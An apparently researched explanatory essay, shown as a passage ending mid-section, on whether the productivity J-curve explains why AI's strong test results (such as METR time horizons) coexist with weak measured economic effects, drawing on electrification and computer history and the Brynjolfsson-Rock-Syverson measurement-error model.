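# The productivity J-curve and AI: does slow organisational change explain weak measured effects?

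## The puzzle and the terms needed to follow it

The productivity J-curve is a pattern that economists expect in official statistics when firms adopt a major new technology, in which measured productivity first falls below its true value and later rises above it. It arises because firms put money and working time into retraining staff, redesigning processes and building software, and their accounts record much of this investment as a cost of that year. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) modelled the idea formally in *The Productivity J-Curve*, with AI as one of their cases. It is now a common explanation for why AI systems do so well on tests while firms report so little change in output or profit.

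### Test results and field results in late 2026

Capability here means what an AI system can do when it has the task and the information it needs. The capability figures that forecasters argue over most come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts to do a set of tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time the humans needed. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, at which the curve gives the system a 50% chance of success.

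*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and estimated that the best systems' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated as new models are tested, lists GPT-5, from August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours, according to a secondary summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). By May, METR had estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

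That last value is a lower bound, because METR's task set is now near the limit of what it can measure. When METR added Mythos to its chart, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR's earlier *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update METR published in November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes continued exponential gains where a computer can check the answer and weaker performance where the work calls for judgment.

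The trend in these numbers is more certain than their levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling times by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR also warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day of anyone's job. Its tasks are self-contained and come mostly from software, and its human times are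 those of a capable newcomer with no knowledge of the project.

The field figures look very different. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share answering yes rising from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The share is much higher among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the latest six surveys and got 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees. The series is short because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI "in producing goods or services", a narrower question whose answers can't be compared with the current ones. From 19 October 2026 it asks about "Super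 Intelligence" instead, under an executive order, which may make later answers incomparable too.

Other estimates are higher, mostly because they measure something different. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses that pay for an AI product above half by September 2026, but that figure seems to come from the records of the payments company Ramp, whose customers may not be representative of American businesses. The Census share is the most representative measure of firms, though it probably understates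 the share of people who work at firms that use AI.

In the consultancy McKinsey's yearly survey, 39% of respondents in 2025 reported that AI had any effect on their company's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT, a standard measure of profit), according to Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025). These are self-reports, but most respondents did not report even a small effect. Respondents were more positive about their own productivity, which eight in ten said AI had improved in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). In the same survey, the share of respondents reporting workforce cuts was about half the share who had expected them a year earlier.

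### The argument and the forecasting question

The J-curve argument reconciles the two sets of figures by holding that AI, like electric power and computers before it, benefits firms only after they have reorganised around it. Reorganising takes years, and most of what firms build along the way (new routines, trained people, cleaned-up data) never appears in their accounts as an asset. Official statistics therefore count the effort spent on building these assets but leave out the assets themselves. When the assets later raise sales, the statistics count the gain as productivity because they never recorded the assets. On this view, one would expect weak figures in 2026 even if the systems were as capable as their test results suggest.

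This affects two kinds of timeline forecast differently. A capability forecast estimates when AI systems will be able to do some stated thing, such as carrying out AI research unaided. An economic forecast estimates when AI will visibly change output or employment. If firms need ten years to reorganise, the economic effect comes ten years later, but the capability date may not change. So a capability forecaster who accepts the J-curve argument has grounds for giving weak field results less weight as evidence that AI capability is low. If the argument fails, the same results may mean that tests overstate what the systems can do at work.

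The question has become more pressing because some well-known forecasters have brought their dates forward. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as now expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, a runaway process in which AI systems speed up their own improvement. The magazine adds that many premises behind such forecasts remain hotly contested. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* describes the split from the sceptics' side. He writes that people who regard AI as a normal technology prefer to watch market indicators, while a critic of his points to METR's curve and others like it.

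### Labour productivity, total factor productivity and growth accounting

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. A small economy that produces $100 million of goods and services in a year from 2 million hours of work has a labour productivity of $50 an hour. The next year, its output rises by 4% to $104 million, its hours worked rise by 1% to 2.02 million, and its stock of machines and buildings grows by 3%. Its labour productivity is now about $51.50 an hour, a rise of about 3%.

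Some of that rise comes simply from people having more equipment to work with. Growth accounting separates this part out by splitting output growth into the contributions of labour, capital and a remainder. It weights the growth of each input by that input's share of income, on the assumption that wages and the returns to capital reflect what each adds to output. Suppose wages take 70% of income here and capital 30%. Then:

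Remainder = 4% − (0.7 × 1%) − (0.3 × 3%) = 4% − 0.7% − 0.9% = 2.4%

The remainder is the growth of total factor productivity, or TFP. The other 0.6 points of the 3% rise in labour productivity come from having more capital per hour worked. Economists often treat TFP as a measure of technology and organisation, but because it is calculated as a remainder, it also includes any errors in measuring output, hours or capital. The J-curve argument is about one such error.

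### General-purpose technology and intangible capital

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions by its users. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the concept in 1995. Electric power and computers are the usual examples. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The users' inventions are the slow part, because each firm has to work out for itself what the technology is good for and what else must change.

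Whether AI belongs in this class depends partly on how widely people use it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence from the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot that companies buy for their staff. The volume of text the chatbot produced grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among firms that were already customers at the start. Staff used it for writing, planning, data analysis, legal work and finance, among other tasks, and Chatterji and colleagues call this breadth consistent with a general-purpose technology. They work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, and their data cover only its customers. Heavy use also doesn't prove benefit, and Chatterji and colleagues note that initial adoption "does not imply effective deployment".

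A firm that has adopted a technology needs complementary investment to deploy it well. The term covers whatever the firm must spend or build, beyond buying the technology, before the technology pays off. An insurer that buys an AI system to handle claims has to write down rules that its staff know only from memory, connect the system to old databases, and decide who is responsible for a wrong payment. The licence may cost less than any of these. Much of this spending creates intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form, such as trained staff, redesigned processes and software. Accountants record some of it as investment, such as purchased software, but they book much of the rest, including most training and reorganisation, as an ordinary expense, as if the firm had used it up within the year.

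### Why a capable technology may show weak results

If AI could have brought the small economy's output to $104 million in the second year, but statisticians record only $102 million, measured TFP growth is 0.4% instead of 2.4% for the same hours and capital. At least three quite different events could explain the missing $2 million.

One possible explanation is mismeasurement. People spent part of the year building new processes around AI, and those processes are worth $2 million. The economy produced $104 million, but $2 million of that was an asset that nobody recorded. Another is an adjustment cost. Work stalled while staff switched from old procedures to new ones, and $2 million of output was never produced. A third is slow adoption. Most firms have not bought the technology, or have bought it but use it for little beyond drafting emails, so there was no gain to record and no output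 was lost.

| Cause | Goods and services sold | Unrecorded assets built | Measured TFP growth | True TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortfall | $104m | none | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Mismeasurement | $102m | $2m | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Adjustment cost | $102m | none | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Slow adoption | $102m | none | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Strictly, the productivity J-curve describes a measurement error. In the model by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, official figures understate productivity growth early on and overstate it later. The size of the error depends on how fast unrecorded investment grows compared with the stock of assets it creates. In public debate, people use the term more loosely for almost any account in which AI disappoints now and brings benefits later.

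The looseness matters because the three causes apply to different evidence. Mismeasured output cannot explain a low Census share, which measures use, not output. It could help explain why most of McKinsey's respondents in 2025 reported no effect on profit, since a firm that records retraining as an expense in the year it happens will report less profit than it has, in a sense, earned. It cannot explain why a trial that times workers on a task finds no speed-up.

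Slow adoption is also hard to reconcile with a large J-curve, because firms that have barely begun to use AI have probably not built many unrecorded assets around it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI, but that executives themselves use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Executives' use is a poor guide to how much engineers or call-centre staff use AI, and a few large firms could be spending heavily while the rest wait. Still, anyone who attributes weak measured effects to unrecorded investment should be able to identify firms that are making it.

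### The competing positions

Proponents of the J-curve explanation hold that AI's effects are real but delayed, and that the figures will improve once firms have finished the organisational changes AI requires. Others, including the technology writer Ramez Naam, hold that AI systems still lack abilities that jobs require. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google, AI systems reach 80% success only on tasks that take minutes, compared with about four hours on METR's chart. A third view is that the field figures are roughly right and AI's true effect is slow or small. This would fit the finding by Yotzov and colleagues that nine in ten executives said AI had changed neither employment nor productivity at their firms over the past three years.

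## The case from history: electric power and computers

The J-curve argument relies heavily on two earlier technologies, electric power and computers, and the economic historian Paul David did the most to link them. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) addressed economists who could not understand why TFP growth had vanished just as microelectronics and new communications technologies were spreading. He replied that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about the dynamo, which generates electric current. In 1899, about 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

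### From one steam engine to a motor on each machine

Until late in the nineteenth century, most factories ran on a single water wheel or steam engine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from these line shafts to shorter shafts, and from there to the machines. All the shafting turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and turning it took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. One broken shaft could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work called for a different order.

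Factories began using electric motors in about 1883, at first only to replace the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The owners wanted electricity because it could bring cheap water power from a dam upriver, and they changed nothing else inside the mill.

In the early 1890s some firms began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops. Firms could switch off a group they weren't using, and this arrangement, called group drive, typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel was only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost. Group drive also gave firms some freedom in designing their buildings. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built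 a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to power from one steam engine. Within each shop, though, the machines still stood in line under a shaft.

The last step was unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. A few manufacturers tried it before 1900, but most engineers advised against it for all but the largest machines. A motor that drove a group of machines only had to supply their average load, because they rarely all needed full power at once. With unit drive, each motor had to meet its own machine's peak load, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity.

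In return, firms got a factory without shafts. They could arrange machines in the order of the work and move one without disturbing the rest. Cranes could travel overhead in any part of the plant. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter, with skylights, and often only one storey high. A growing firm could add a wing without rehanging shafts. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so they probably overstate what an ordinary factory gained.

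The shares in the table below come from figures that Devine compiled for census years in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. Nobody at the time counted how many factories used each arrangement, so he inferred the last column from engineering debates, textbooks, machine design and the growth of the electric utilities.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Steam share | Main electric arrangement |
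|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | Motors turning the old line shafts |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | Line shafts, with group drive spreading |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | Group drive |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | Group drive, with unit drive spreading |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | Unit drive |

### Why factories took so long

Some of the delay came from power supply and machinery, not organisation. Utilities offered cheap power only after engineers had developed the steam turbine and long-distance transmission by alternating current. In 1909, factories still generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. By 1919, most of that capacity ran on purchased power. Manufacturers also had to redesign machine tools, which they had built to run off belts. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range to take individual motors.

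David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, accept that supply mattered but attribute most of the slow pace before the 1920s to old factories. Plants built around shafts and belts still worked, and it didn't pay to scrap them. Firms added motors to their existing plants, and many waited for the investment boom of the 1920s to build new ones around unit drive. Devine adds that manufacturers' thinking about electricity also changed slowly. They first saw it as a way to bring power to the factory, then as a way to distribute power inside it, and only later as a reason to rearrange production.

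This history only partly fits the J-curve. A manufacturer who kept his steam engine in 1905 because it had years of life left was adopting slowly, not building unrecorded assets, so the official figures correctly showed no gain. The J-curve better fits firms that had bought motors and were still working out how to use them, and no one measured how much they spent on that.

### The surge of the 1920s

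Measured productivity eventually rose substantially. Devine reproduces John Kendrick's indexes of output, hours and capital in American manufacturing. Growth accounting with the same 70% and 30% income shares as the earlier example gives the following annual rates.

| Period | Output | Hours worked | Capital | TFP (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909–1919 | 3.5% | 2.3% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| 1919–1929 | 5.1% | −0.5% | 0.7% | 5.2% |

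In the first decade, manufacturers raised output by adding much more capital and labour. In the second, output grew faster although hours fell and capital barely rose. The income shares are only illustrative, but David and Wright reach much the same result. They find that TFP growth in manufacturing was below 1% a year for about three decades and above 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Across the private economy, TFP rose by about 22% over the 1920s, or 2% a year.

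David and Wright's evidence that electricity contributed much to the acceleration in productivity growth comes from the pattern across industries. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major manufacturing groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few separate inventions. Capital per unit of output rose in all 17 industry groups between 1899 and 1909 but fell in all but two in the 1920s, as one would expect if factories were removing line shafts and using their machines more fully. Industries that electrified more also tended to gain more output per unit of capital.

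### How much of the surge electricity explains

Even David and Wright think technology alone is an inadequate explanation. Mass immigration from Europe had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, but the war interrupted it and legislation in the early 1920s ended it. Relative to the general price level, the hourly industrial wage was 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, workers changed jobs less often, and managers had a strong reason to economise on labour. Ford's assembly-line methods were also spreading. David and Wright attribute the gain in the 1920s to two largely independent changes, one in technology and one in the labour market, but do not estimate how much each contributed.

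Productivity growth may also have accelerated earlier than the standard account implies. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, used a statistical filter to separate the long-run trend in American labour productivity from the business cycle. They date the acceleration in the trend to 1906–1924 and treat part of the gain of the 1920s as cyclical. If they are right, the acceleration began when electric motors supplied less than a quarter of factory power and unit drive was still rare. Reorganisation around unit drive could then have caused at most the later part of the acceleration.

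Other countries adopted the same technology under different conditions, so their experience provides a further check. Ristuccia and Solomou give these figures for growth in manufacturing labour productivity:

| Country | Earlier period | Annual growth | Later period | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1889–1906 | 1.3% | 1906–1929 | 2.2% |
| Britain | 1870–1913 | 1.3% | 1929–1937 | 2.5% |
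| Japan | 1896–1927 | 0.9% | 1927–1938 | 3.1% |
| Germany | 1885–1913 | 2.1% | 1925–1938 | 2.8% |

Germany's growth after 1925 looks fast, but German industry had grown nearly as fast in 1885–1895 and 1902–1913, and it had ground to recover after the war. Ristuccia and Solomou found no acceleration in the German trend, though in 2002 they still saw a correlation between electrification and faster growth in the other three countries. They became more sceptical after adding France to the comparison. In *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) conclude that electric power brought no general productivity boost of the kind many models predict, and that gains differed widely between countries.

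The British evidence partly supports both sides. David and Wright report that TFP growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% in 1924–1937, and that capital per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group, much as in America. British industry also electrified faster once it started. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, the country built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Yet Britain's productivity gain was far smaller than America's. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience of managing with expensive labour and could draw on a growing supply of high-school graduates. So electrification changed factories in similar ways in both countries, but its effect on productivity depended heavily on other conditions.

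Steam, the usual third example, took longer to raise growth and raised it less. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, used growth accounting to estimate that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after James Watt's invention. Steam realised its potential only with high-pressure engines after 1850. Most of the delay therefore came from waiting for better engines, which makes it weak evidence of how long firms need to reorganise around a technology that already works well. Even at its peak, steam added less to annual growth than computers and communications technology did.

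### Computers and the Solow paradox

Robert Solow made his remark about the computer age, which became known as the Solow paradox, in a 1987 book review, when American productivity growth had been poor for over a decade. David and Wright's explanation is that firms were using computers much as earlier firms had used the first electric motors. Computing equipment provided under 2% of the services of American business equipment in 1979 and still only about 14% in 1990. Many firms added personal computers to their existing mainframes and used the PCs partly as display terminals. Staff produced more reports, and better-looking ones, but their work was organised largely as before. Measured output also missed some real improvements, such as airline booking desks that answered the phone all night.

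Nicholas Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, doubts that there was much of a paradox to explain. He compares the growth contributions of steam, electricity, and information and communications technology by the same accounting method, and finds that the contribution of computers and communications was already relatively large before 1995. He thinks the puzzle is why economists expected more so soon. An input that makes up a small part of a country's capital cannot add much to national growth, however useful it is to its owners. On this reading, the effect of computers looks delayed mainly because observers noticed them long before firms had bought many of them.

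Productivity growth then picked up. Output per hour in American private business grew by 1.5% a year in 1990–1995 and one percentage point faster in 1995–1998. TFP growth, which had been 0.5–0.6% a year, rose by 0.8 percentage points. Chad Syverson, one of the economists behind the J-curve model, reports in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017) that labour productivity growth averaged 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3% from 2005 to 2015.

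The acceleration is the best evidence that David's comparison was at least partly right, since he had made it five years before productivity growth picked up. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve, in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), attributed about two thirds of the acceleration to making and using information technology. But when chip factories make much better chips each year at lower prices, national productivity rises even if no office changes how it works, so only the gains among the firms that used computers support the J-curve argument.

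The slowdown after 2004 is harder to reconcile with the comparison to electric power. American manufacturing TFP growth also fell after 1929, to about 2% a year, but that was still well above the rate before the First World War. After 2004, labour productivity growth fell back to roughly its early 1990s rate or lower. If the comparison holds, computers produced one decade of strong productivity growth, at a time when firms were still buying more of them and connecting them to the internet.

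### What happened inside firms

National figures mix firms that reorganised with firms that never bought a computer, so studies of individual firms show the mechanism more clearly. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Brynjolfsson and Hitt used data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994 to compare growth in each firm's computer capital with growth in its productivity. Measured over one year, computers added about as much to output as expected from their cost, but over five to seven years they added up to five times as much.

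If computers account for 1% of a firm's costs and the firm increases its stock of them by 10%, an ordinary return would be about 0.1% more output. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's largest estimates, which measure changes over long periods, correspond to about 0.5%. They argue that the extra gain reflects complementary investment that firms make over several years and that standard calculations leave out.

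Some of the rise with time could come from errors in surveys of firms' computers. Random errors weaken comparisons over short spans more than long ones, because real changes have had less time to build up. Firms that were going to do well anyway may also have bought more computers. Still, a fivefold difference is large, and the reorganisation account predicts this pattern.

In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt combined computer and financial records for about 300 large firms with a survey of how work was organised, for example whether staff worked in self-managing teams and decided their own pace and methods. Computers were most strongly associated with higher productivity in firms that gave staff this kind of authority and employed more skilled people. This supports the idea that computers raise productivity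 more when work is organised to suit them. But the survey was done only once, in the mid-1990s, after most of the period covered by the computer data. The study therefore could not test whether a firm's returns rose after it reorganised, and well-run firms may simply have been good at both using computers and organising work.

The strongest evidence against the computer story comes from manufacturing. In *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues compared American manufacturing industries that invested heavily in computers with those that invested less, excluding industries that make computers. They found some sign of faster productivity growth in the heavy investors, depending on the measure, but none after the late 1990s. Where output per worker rose, output and employment were both falling, and employment was falling faster. An industry whose costs fall because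 of better technology should normally sell more.

That result seriously weakens the claim that computers brought a broad and lasting transformation. But it covers only manufacturing, which is a small part of the American economy, and many of the gains credited to computers came in retailing, wholesaling and finance. Import competition may also have cut output in some of the manufacturing industries for reasons unrelated to computers. Yet the effects of electric power in the 1920s were clearest in manufacturing and reached almost every branch of it, so supporters of the comparison with electricity need to explain why computers did so much less there.

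### The technologies that never paid

The historical cases are also a biased sample, because economists usually call a technology general-purpose after it has succeeded. Technologies that disappointed early and never recovered are left out, so any early disappointment among the cases studied was followed by large gains.

Suppose ten technologies look promising, all ten show weak results for twenty years, and three of them then transform industry. A historian who studies only those three will find that transformation always followed the weak results, but someone who predicted it for all ten in year ten would have been right about only three. The actual number of failures is unknown, because nobody has compiled a list of technologies that looked as promising as electricity did in 1900 but had little effect.

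Supporters can answer that economists can check a technology for the defining features before national productivity changes. This helps only if the criteria are strict, and David and Wright worried in 1999 that they were not. By then, economists' lists included the waterwheel, the factory system, lasers and the internet. David and Wright doubted that history was long enough for so many separate revolutions.

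The famous historical cases may make long delays look more typical than they are. Economists wrote about electricity and computers because the effects of these technologies seemed late. A technology that raised output within a few years would have given them no delay to explain.

### How long a delay lasts

People who cite these cases often say the productivity gains took 20 to 40 years to appear. The starting date one chooses mostly determines where a case falls in that range, or whether it falls outside it.

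| Technology | Counting from | Counting to | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's invention | Peak effect on British growth | about 100 years |
| Electric power | First factory motors, 1883 | Surge in manufacturing TFP, 1919 | 36 years |
| Electric power | First factory motors, 1883 | Start of trend acceleration, 1906 | 23 years |
| Electric power | 5% of factory drive, 1899 | Surge in manufacturing TFP, 1919 | 20 years |
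| Computers | First commercial machines, about 1951 | US acceleration, 1995 | 44 years |
| Computers | First commercial microprocessor, 1971 | US acceleration, 1995 | 24 years |
| Computers | IBM's personal computer, 1981 | US acceleration, 1995 | 14 years |

The right starting point depends on what the delay is meant to include. Counting from the first motor includes the years when motors were weak and electricity was expensive. A forecaster who wants to know how long firms take to reorganise around a technology that already works should start counting later, which gives a shorter delay.

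The lag within a single firm seems to be shorter than the national delay. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that among firms already buying computers, measured returns rose over five to seven years. Their data span only eight years, so they could not have detected a longer lag, but five to seven years is well below any national delay in the table. The rest of the national delay would then come from firms that started late and from improvements in the technology itself. There is a precedent for twenty years of disappointing national results, but it doesn't follow that a firm with no gains after twenty years of intensive use is still on course.

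The cases show that a useful technology can spread for decades before national productivity responds, so weak early figures alone can't show that a technology is useless. But two or three overlapping and disputed cases are too few to establish an average delay or a longest plausible one, let alone the delay for AI. David and Wright made much the same distinction for computers in 1999. They thought the record of electrification made it reasonable to say that it was too early to be disappointed, but they warned that this was different from predicting a surge.

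## How unrecorded investment lowers measured productivity, and by how much

Nobody measured what factory owners spent on learning to use electric motors. For more recent technologies, Brynjolfsson and colleagues try to infer this kind of unrecorded investment from share prices, then correct the official productivity figures for it.

### A firm that redesigns its processes

Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes goods worth $100,000 a year. It buys no materials and adds no machines, so its measured TFP follows its sales per worker. For the first three years, ten workers leave production to redesign the firm's processes around a new technology. Their time is worth $1 million a year, the value of the goods they would otherwise have made. At the start of year 4, the firm switches to the new processes and the ten return to production. Sales settle at $10.3 million a year, 3% above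 their original level.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning | Sales | Unrecorded assets built | Measured productivity (year 0 = 100) | True TFP (year 0 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $10.0m | none | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | $9.0m | $1.0m | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $9.0m | $1.0m | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | $9.0m | $1.0m | 90 | 100 |
| 4 onwards | 100 | 0 | $10.3m | none | 103 | 100 |

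In years 1 to 3, the firm's accountants book the ten workers' wages as an ordinary cost. Sales are 10% lower with the same number of staff, so the firm looks 10% less productive. But it still produces $10 million a year, with $9 million in goods and $1 million in new processes. From year 4 the error reverses. The same 100 workers sell 3% more than at the start, which looks like a productivity gain, but they are now using $3 million of processes that are missing from the accounts. The extra $300,000 a year is a 10% return on those processes, much as if the firm had bought a $3 million machine.

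Because 10% is an ordinary return, true TFP never changes in this example. If sales had risen to $11 million instead, the ordinary return would account for 3 points of the 10% increase, and the other 7 would be a true rise in TFP. Official figures would count all 10 points as TFP growth, overstating the real gain.

Hidden investment distorts measured productivity growth only when that investment rises or falls. Measured productivity falls by 10% in year 1, stays flat in years 2 and 3, and rises by 14% in year 4. In years 2 and 3 its level is still 10% too low, but its growth rate is correct because the firm's hidden investment is the same as the year before.

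If the ten workers had spent the three years in fruitless meetings instead, the $3 million would be an adjustment cost, and true TFP would also have fallen to 90.

The name "J-curve" comes from international trade. Lawrence Summers pointed out to Brynjolfsson and colleagues that their curve resembled the one trade economists use to describe what happens after a country's currency falls. Imports immediately cost more, so the trade balance worsens, and it improves only later, as buyers change their habits.

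### The formula for the error

In their 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the error for a whole economy. For each type of capital, such as software or computers, one calculates the following product, and then adds up the products:

True TFP growth − measured TFP growth = sum of (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Here z is the price of a recorded asset and λ is what the asset is worth to the firm once everything that goes with it is in place. Their ratio, λ/z, is the intangible multiplier. If a firm buys software for $1 million and the firm's market value rises by $3 million, the multiplier is 3. Subtracting 1 leaves $2 of unrecorded intangibles and adjustment costs for each recorded dollar. If the multiplier is 1, there are no such unrecorded amounts and no resulting error in measured productivity.

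The next factor, zI/Y, is recorded investment in that type of asset as a share of measured output. Multiplying it by λ/z − 1 gives unrecorded investment as a share of output. If firms spend very little on a technology, it can't cause a large error in national figures unless λ/z − 1 is very large.

The last factor is the growth of investment, g_I, minus the growth of the capital stock, g_K. Investment growth enters because hidden assets are output, so when firms build more of them than last year, official figures miss part of output growth. Capital growth enters because existing hidden assets are also inputs. They help produce goods that statisticians do count, and growth accounting attributes their contribution to TFP. Nobody observes how fast the hidden stock grows, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that it grows as fast as recorded capital. Both effects have the same weight because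 every dollar of output is also somebody's income, so counting hidden investment adds the same amount to output and to capital income.

Suppose the multiplier is 10 and firms' recorded investment in the technology is 1% of output. Hidden investment is then 9% of output, and the error depends on the two growth rates:

| Phase | Growth of investment | Growth of capital | True minus measured TFP growth |
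|---|---|---|---|
| Build-up | 8% | 3% | 9% × 5% = +0.45 points |
| Levelling off | 1% | 3% | 9% × (−2%) = −0.18 points |
| Steady state | 3% | 3% | 0 |

The measurement error changes sign because investment cannot grow faster than the capital stock indefinitely. Early on, the stock is small and spending on it rises quickly. Once most firms have what they need, spending levels off while the stock keeps growing for a time, and the unrecorded inputs begin to outweigh the unrecorded output.

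In the steady state, firms still build hidden assets worth 9% of measured output every year, and official figures still leave them out. But the missing output and the missing inputs now grow at the same rate, so leaving out both does not distort TFP growth. Leaving out both can also cause little distortion earlier if firms use hidden assets mainly to build more hidden assets, for instance when retrained staff redesign further processes, because neither the input nor the output then appears in the figures.

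The formula changed somewhat in the revised version of January 2020. There, Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure true TFP growth against all output, including hidden investment, and write it as a weighted average:

True TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (g_I − g_K)

The weight η is hidden investment's share of all output, which in the example is 9/109, or about 8%. If measured TFP growth is 1%, true growth during the build-up is about 1.33%, compared with 1.45% under the 2018 formula. In the steady state, true growth is about 0.92%, so a small error remains. The two formulas lead to the same conclusion for most purposes, but the revised one gives somewhat smaller corrections, which is probably one reason the later estimates are lower.

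### Estimating hidden assets from share prices

Firms' accounts cannot supply the multiplier the formula needs, because they leave out the assets in question, but share prices might. Someone who buys shares in the firm with the redesigned processes also gets a stake in those processes, and should be willing to pay for it. If investors value firms correctly, a firm's market value should equal the value of all its assets, recorded or not.

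Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore use a regression to compare the market value of listed American firms from 1962 to 2017 with the assets on their books and their accumulated spending on research and development (R&D). The regression estimates how much more investors pay, on average, for a firm with one dollar more of each asset. An asset should add about one dollar if no unrecorded investment accompanies it. But if firms that spend a dollar on computers usually also spend a dollar on training, a dollar of computers will seem to be worth two, because the regression has no separate figure for training. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias and normally treat it as a flaw, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues use it to estimate the unrecorded investment.

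Each dollar of total recorded assets is associated with almost exactly $1 of market value, as expected. Each dollar of R&D is associated with $2.16 to $2.84 of market value, depending on whether the comparison is across all firms, across firms in the same industry and year, or within one firm over time. These estimates fall to between $1.51 and $1.95 when Brynjolfsson and colleagues also account for accumulated overhead spending, which they use as a rough measure of a firm's organisation. So a multiplier of 2 to 3 for R&D may include some assets that belong to the firm's general management rather than to R&D.

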